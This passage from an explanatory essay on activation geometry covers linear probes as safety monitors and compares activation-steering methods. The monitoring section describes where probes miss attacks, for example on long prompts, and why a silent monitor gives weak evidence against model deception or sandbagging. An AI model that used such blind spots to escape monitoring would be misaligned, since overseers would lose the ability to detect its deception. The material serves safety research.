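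The method is also not completely neutral about geometry, because rebuilding an activation accurately depends mostly on its large components. In the two-symbol onion code, a description that named only the first token would still account for 99 percent of the variance, so training would only weakly reward the describing model for mentioning the second.

The method also writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, which takes so much compute that in May 2026 Anthropic considered it impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. Lindsey (2026), who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that by December the company was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey adds that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

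Such tools are increasingly needed because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what models do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### What it means when no alarm sounds

There is a good practical case for linear tools. They take little compute, they already screen traffic to a major model, and the failures that researchers have diagnosed came mainly from averaging over too many tokens or training on too narrow a dataset. A team can fix both problems without settling which geometry is right. If a curved representation or an onion code causes trouble later, the team can add a more complicated probe.

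This argument is strongest for alarms. Anthropic's system sends a suspicious exchange to a second classifier, so a mistaken alarm from the probe costs little. When no alarm sounds, the exchange usually gets no second check, and how much reassurance that gives depends on the miss rate:

odds of harm after no alarm = odds before × miss rate / (1 − false alarm rate)

In Kramár and colleagues' study, the linear probe that averages over all tokens misses 13.7 percent of attacks when prompts are short, so the absence of an alarm cuts the odds of an attack by a factor of about seven. When prompts are long, it misses 99.1 percent, so the absence of an alarm leaves the odds almost unchanged, and the probe's output doesn't indicate which case applies.

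Researchers can measure the miss rate for cyberattacks because they can collect thousands of examples. They have few genuine cases of deception by a model, and the cases they construct may differ from the ones a monitor needs to catch. In Yoo and Skapars' experiment, a probe trained on one kind of deception did only slightly better than guessing on another, so it would have been of little use for ruling out sandbagging.

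Linear searches can also miss information that is there, as happened when Merullo and colleagues looked for the relation between a company and its chief executive. Finding no deception direction is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't deceptive. A failed search with a non-linear probe is somewhat better evidence, but such probes can miss a code too, as the recurrent networks show.

The choice between the four accounts makes little practical difference when monitoring for known kinds of misuse with plenty of examples. It matters more when someone wants to conclude that a property is absent. The manifold account is currently the most useful guide for that, since curves do occur in large models and testing the probe over the property's whole range is a simple precaution. An onion code would impair a monitor more than a curve would, but it remains a hypothetical risk in language models.

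Teams can estimate how often a monitor misses hidden properties by deliberately training one into a model, as Anthropic did with the chocolate-loving Haiku, and counting the misses. The estimate may be too low, because a deliberately trained property could be easier to detect than one that develops during ordinary training.

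## Which account matters for steering a model

A wrong description of the geometry does more harm in steering than in monitoring. A probe used for monitoring still works on a curved feature if a flat boundary separates the cases that matter. But steering puts a new activation into the network, and the later layers have to process it even if nothing like it occurred in training.

Suppose a network represents the four seasons as evenly spaced points on a circle, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The step from spring to summer is (−1, 1), but it doesn't work as a general "next season" direction. Adding it to winter gives (−1, 0), which is autumn, so the edit moves the season backwards. Adding it to summer gives (−1, 2), which is more than twice as far from the centre as any season. If "later in the year" were a single direction, the same vector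 would work from every starting point.

The edited activation has to be close enough to natural activations, in the directions that later layers use, for those layers to respond normally. It almost never matches an activation that some text produces, and it doesn't have to.

### Adding a vector

The standard method uses the mean difference. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, applied it to twelve traits and topics, including joy and humour, in eleven language models. They computed the vector v at one layer from 500 texts that showed a trait and 500 that didn't. They then replaced each activation h in the prompt with

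h + α·v

where α is the steering strength.

Their theory starts from a simplified model in which steering multiplies each word's probability by e^(α·M) and rescales the results to add up to 1. M measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the word is after texts that show the trait. Suppose M is 0 for "table", 1 for "glad" and 2 for "ecstatic". The probabilities, in percent, are then

| Strength α | "table" | "glad" | "ecstatic" |
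|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 42.6 | 31.5 | 25.9 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 13.8 | 83.7 |

The combined probability of the two happy words rises from 10 to 97.5 percent, but "glad" rises and then falls as "ecstatic" replaces it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that most words follow this pattern and also found it in real models. Intermediate steering strengths are the useful ones, because the trait is clear but several words are still likely.

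They also proved that a small push raises the model's prediction error in proportion to α². A perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its error, so a tiny push in any direction barely raises the error, but a larger one always raises it. At extreme strengths, v outweighs everything else in the residual stream, and the output stops depending on the prompt.

Garbled text under strong steering is weak evidence for curvature. Wurgaft and colleagues cite the poor fluency of steered text as a sign that straight-line steering assumes the wrong geometry, but the simplified model is entirely linear, and steering it too strongly still ruins its output.

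### Behaviours that resist steering

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested mean differences on 36 sets of two-option questions about a model's behaviour and personality. For each set, Braun computed a vector from 250 pairs of activations at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat and tried it on 500 new questions. Steering usually helped on average, but it favoured the wrong answer on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across sets.

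Two geometric measures predicted which behaviours would steer well. One was directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference in activations and the steering vector. The other was separation, the gap between the two groups of activations along the steering vector, divided by their spread.

When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel and leave a short steering vector. A typical difference was about twice as long as the vector in the most steerable sets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences in a set have the same length, these ratios correspond to an average cosine between the differences and the vector of 0.5 and less than 0.25, respectively.

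Braun also built vectors from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors for one behaviour could point in very different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, yet if steering worked badly for a behaviour with one kind of prompt, it tended to work badly with the others. Braun concludes that poor steering is caused by how the model represents the behaviour, and that behaviours that can't be steered reliably probably have non-linear representations.

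The evidence for the first conclusion is good, but the second doesn't follow. In the standard prompts, each activation comes from an answer such as "A" or "B", and either letter can be the one that shows the behaviour. Suppose every difference has a component of 1 for the behaviour and a perpendicular component of +1.7 or −1.7 for the letter. Each difference then has a length of about 2, but the letter components cancel in the average, which has a length of 1. This gives the ratio of about 2 found in the most steerable sets, without requiring a curve, and a letter component of 3.9 gives the ratio of 4. If the letter components don't cancel completely, the vector also favours one letter. A vector that only favoured one letter would push half the questions the wrong way, as happened in the worst sets.

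The answer letters can't fully explain the unreliability, because steering vectors from prompts without an appended answer were no more reliable. Those prompts also raised directional agreement without improving the steering, so low agreement looks more like a symptom of unreliable steering than a cause of it. Braun acknowledges that the findings are correlations and come from one model and one steering method.

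Other linear explanations could also account for steering failures. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) attributes unpredictable steering to several overlapping linear concepts, whose mixture differs between examples. A poor choice of layer or token can also make a concept look unsteerable. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of such concepts became steerable after slight changes to these choices. *SteeringControl* (2025) compared five methods on two models and found that success depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour.

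### Curveball steering

If the right direction changes from place to place, a steering method should change direction too. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this with a polynomial version of principal component analysis, which treats each activation as if it also contained the squares, and sometimes the cubes, of its coordinates and their products. For example, points on the curve b = a² lie on a flat plane once a² is a separate coordinate. The method maps an activation into this larger space, adds a fixed step there, maps the result back, and restores the part of the activation that the mapping left out. A straight step in the larger space can be curved in the original one.

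Raval and colleagues first tested Curveball on artificial data whose curvature they could set. They placed two classes of points on patches of a sphere, embedded the sphere in 512 dimensions, and steered points from one class towards the other. In 72.9 percent of the combinations of curvature and steering strength, Curveball came about as close to the target class as linear steering, or closer. The two methods performed similarly on the flattest spheres. On the most curved ones, linear steering pushed points far off the surface, while Curveball strayed about a third as far.

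The spheres shrank as their curvature rose, but the range of steering strengths stayed the same. A straight push of a given length therefore overshot more on the more curved spheres, so linear steering may have failed partly because the pushes were too large.

The language-model results are mixed. On multiple-choice questions about four attitudes, such as self-awareness, Curveball shifted the answers more in seven of eight combinations of model and attitude. For writing style, another language model scored how far steering increased each trait, out of 100:

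| Trait | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

Linear steering won four of these comparisons and tied one, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that Curveball "consistently outperforms" it. In the multiple-choice tests on Phi, linear steering moved the answers by less than 3 percentage points for every attitude. The baseline may be this weak because the layer was poorly chosen.

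Raval and colleagues also present direct evidence that activation space is curved. They trained autoencoders to compress activations into a few coordinates, then divided the length of the shortest path between two points by the straight-line distance between their compressed coordinates. They treat ratios far from 1 as evidence against a flat space. But a flat space also gives such ratios if the autoencoder rescales it. If decoding doubles all distances, every ratio is 2, and if it stretches one axis more than another, the ratios vary.

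### Steering without labels

To fit their curves, Wurgaft and colleagues had to label examples with their values, put the values in order and decide whether the curve closes into a loop. Steering along these curves kept the model's outputs closer to its natural ones than steering along straight lines did, by an average factor of 2.8 across weekdays, months, letters and ages.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, do without the labels and the order, though a user still has to supply a list of words, such as the names of the months. They train a small network to re-encode activations so that the distance between two codes matches the distance between the model's output probabilities over those words. They then search for the path between two activations that is shortest by this measure.

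They tested the method on the same four tasks, at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Deviation in the table is the average distance from natural outputs along the path, so lower is better. The last two columns give the percent probability of the target word at the end of the path. The straight path and the labelled curve share one of these columns because they end at the same activation.

| Task (number of values) | Deviation, straight | Deviation, labelled curve | Deviation, label-free | Target, straight or labelled | Target, label-free |
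|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays (7) | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 4.9 | 20.2 |
| Months (12) | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 12.8 | 46.7 |
| Letters (22) | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| Ages (91) | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 13.8 | 78.5 |

The label-free path reached the target more strongly on every task, but it was the most natural route only for weekdays and months. On ages, it passed through 14 percent of the intermediate values, compared with 95 percent for the labelled curve.

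Label-free steering also had an advantage in the comparison, because it replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation while the other two methods edited only a 64-dimensional part of it. When Oozeer and colleagues confined 22 versions of their encoder to those 64 dimensions, none steered noticeably better than a straight line. The gain may therefore come from replacing more of the activation rather than from following a curve. Testing a straight path through all 4,096 dimensions would help settle this, but they left that control for later work.

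The labelled curve did barely better than a straight line here, and slightly worse on months and ages, so the advantage that Wurgaft and colleagues measured doesn't hold in every set-up.

### Does successful steering support the linear account?

If adding a "cheerful" vector makes a model cheerful, it is tempting to conclude that the model stores cheerfulness as that direction. But some vector will work whatever the geometry. For any smooth network and any score of its output, a small push gives

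score(h + α·v) ≈ score(h) + α·(slope · v)

where the slope lists how sensitive the score is to each entry of h. Every v whose dot product with the slope is positive raises the score, and half of all directions meet that condition. Better evidence for the linear account would be a single vector that has the same effect from many starting points and still works when combined with others.

*Behavior Is Not Representation*, presented by Shukla at ICML 2026, tests statistically whether steering vectors encode their concepts. If they do, a sparse autoencoder's breakdown of each vector should contain the feature for its concept. The test covered 950 concepts, four ways of making vectors and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The right feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4 percent of the time, and no combination of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Vectors trained by gradient descent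 changed behaviour the most, yet they were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

Missing features probably can't explain such a low figure, because many of the concepts come from *AxBench* (2025), which drew them from a published list of autoencoder features for this family of models. Some features could still be missing at particular layers, and *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) notes that a concept may be split across several features.

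A more serious problem is that sparse autoencoders can misread steering vectors. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed this on Gemma 2 2B with a vector for how willingly the model accepts correction. The autoencoder broke this vector into almost the same features as a vector of zeros, and the strongest feature had a value of 95 in one case and 89 in the other. Autoencoders are trained on whole activations, which have much larger norms than steering vectors and contain a constant background that is lost when activations are subtracted to make a steering vector. Scaling up the vector increases its norm but doesn't restore the background.

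Autoencoders also can't give a feature a negative value. Of the features that were active on Mayne and colleagues' prompts, 51 percent were stronger on the prompts that lacked the behaviour, so the vector should reduce them. The autoencoder sets these features to zero and may activate an unrelated feature that points the opposite way. Comparing recovery with chance guards only against false matches, so it doesn't catch these errors. A useful control would be to build a vector from a known feature and check that the test finds that feature.

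The features that detect a concept may also differ from the ones that produce it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that most autoencoder features in two Gemma models do one or the other, and few do both. Even in a perfectly linear model, the vector used to read a concept generally differs from the one used to steer it.

Shukla's result is therefore good evidence against treating a vector as a concept's representation just because it steers, but it isn't evidence that the concepts are curved. Studies that don't rely on autoencoders also support distinguishing steering from representation. *Causality ≠ Invariance* examined function vectors, which make a model perform a task it has seen in examples. For the same task, vectors from open-ended questions were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice questions. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* found a subspace that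 could correct a model's judgements of arithmetic and therefore seemed to encode truth. On new examples, a probe on this subspace recovered the model's own prediction perfectly but the true answer only at chance.

There is also some evidence of nonlinear codes. *Steerable but Not Decodable* describes function vectors that steered well although standard linear decoders couldn't read the answer from the activations. A small nonlinear probe could read the answer in five of ten such cases, but nothing the researchers tried could read it in the other five.

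### How far to push

If activations lie on plateaus, a weak push does almost nothing and a slightly stronger one can change the output abruptly. The threshold may differ between prompts, so a strength that is too weak for one could be too strong for another. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that traits mostly appear gradually as strength increases. But they averaged over 12 prompts, and 12 sudden jumps at different strengths can average to a smooth curve.

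Counting polytope walls doesn't give a safe upper limit on steering strength, because their positions didn't predict where a lengthened activation changes its meaning. A team has to find the limit by trial. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output degenerates, then searching below it for the strength that brings out the trait most without reducing accuracy by more than a set amount. Moving an activation towards the centre of a region, as Shafran and colleagues did, has the advantage of a natural stopping point.

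In an onion code, pushes in the same direction can change different items depending on their strength. In the two-symbol code from earlier, the push that turns aa into ba turns it into ab at a tenth of the strength. Someone steering such a code would need to get both the direction and the strength right, but no one has found an onion code in a language model.

Size matters in ordinary models for a simpler reason. How far a steering vector turns an activation depends on the lengths of both. Aparin and Gaintseva point out in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* that steering methods change both an activation's angle and its length, and differ mainly in how they combine the two. Adding a steering vector v to a perpendicular activation h of the same length turns h by 45 degrees at strength 1, 72 degrees at strength 3 and 84 degrees at strength 10. If h is three times as long as v, strength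 1 turns it by only 18 degrees.

The same α can therefore be a strong push in one model and a weak one in another. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), an audit of 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, found that larger models seemed easier to steer when the researchers measured strength in raw units. When they scaled each push to the size of the model's activations and chose the strength on separate data, steering still worked in models of every size, but larger models no longer seemed easier to steer.

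### What a curve costs

| Method | What the user supplies | Work for each edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Two sets of examples, a layer and a strength | One addition |
| Curveball | 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per trait, a layer and a strength | Mapping every new token's activation there and back |
| Labelled curve | Examples of every value, their order, whether the curve closes, and a layer | Finding a point on the curve |
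| Label-free path | A list of words, about 1,000 prompts, a trained encoder and a layer | About 30 seconds of computation per pair of values |

Braun found that about 150 pairs were enough for a stable mean difference on most behaviours. The curved methods need considerably more data. Choosing a layer is a problem for all four, but correcting a mistake takes more work with a curve, because the user has to fit it again. The choice of layer can also determine whether the values between two points appear to mean anything, as it did with the weekdays.

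A user who only wants to reach a known value does not need the curve, because the straight path and the labelled curve end at the same activation, which the user could insert directly. The path matters when the intermediate values are useful, as with a person's age or the temperature in a story. Curvature also matters when a user adds one vector to many different starting points, as in the example of the seasons.

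For most changes of style or sentiment, it is sensible to start with the linear account, since a mean difference takes little compute and matched or beat Curveball in five of the eight style comparisons. The manifold account becomes useful when a concept has many ordered values. To check whether a curve is worth fitting, a team can compute separate mean differences for different groups of examples and compare their directions. A curve would add little if the directions agree. Disagreement could come from curvature or from several overlapping features, so the team would then need to compare straight and curved edits at the same layer, in the same number of dimensions and with the best strength for each.
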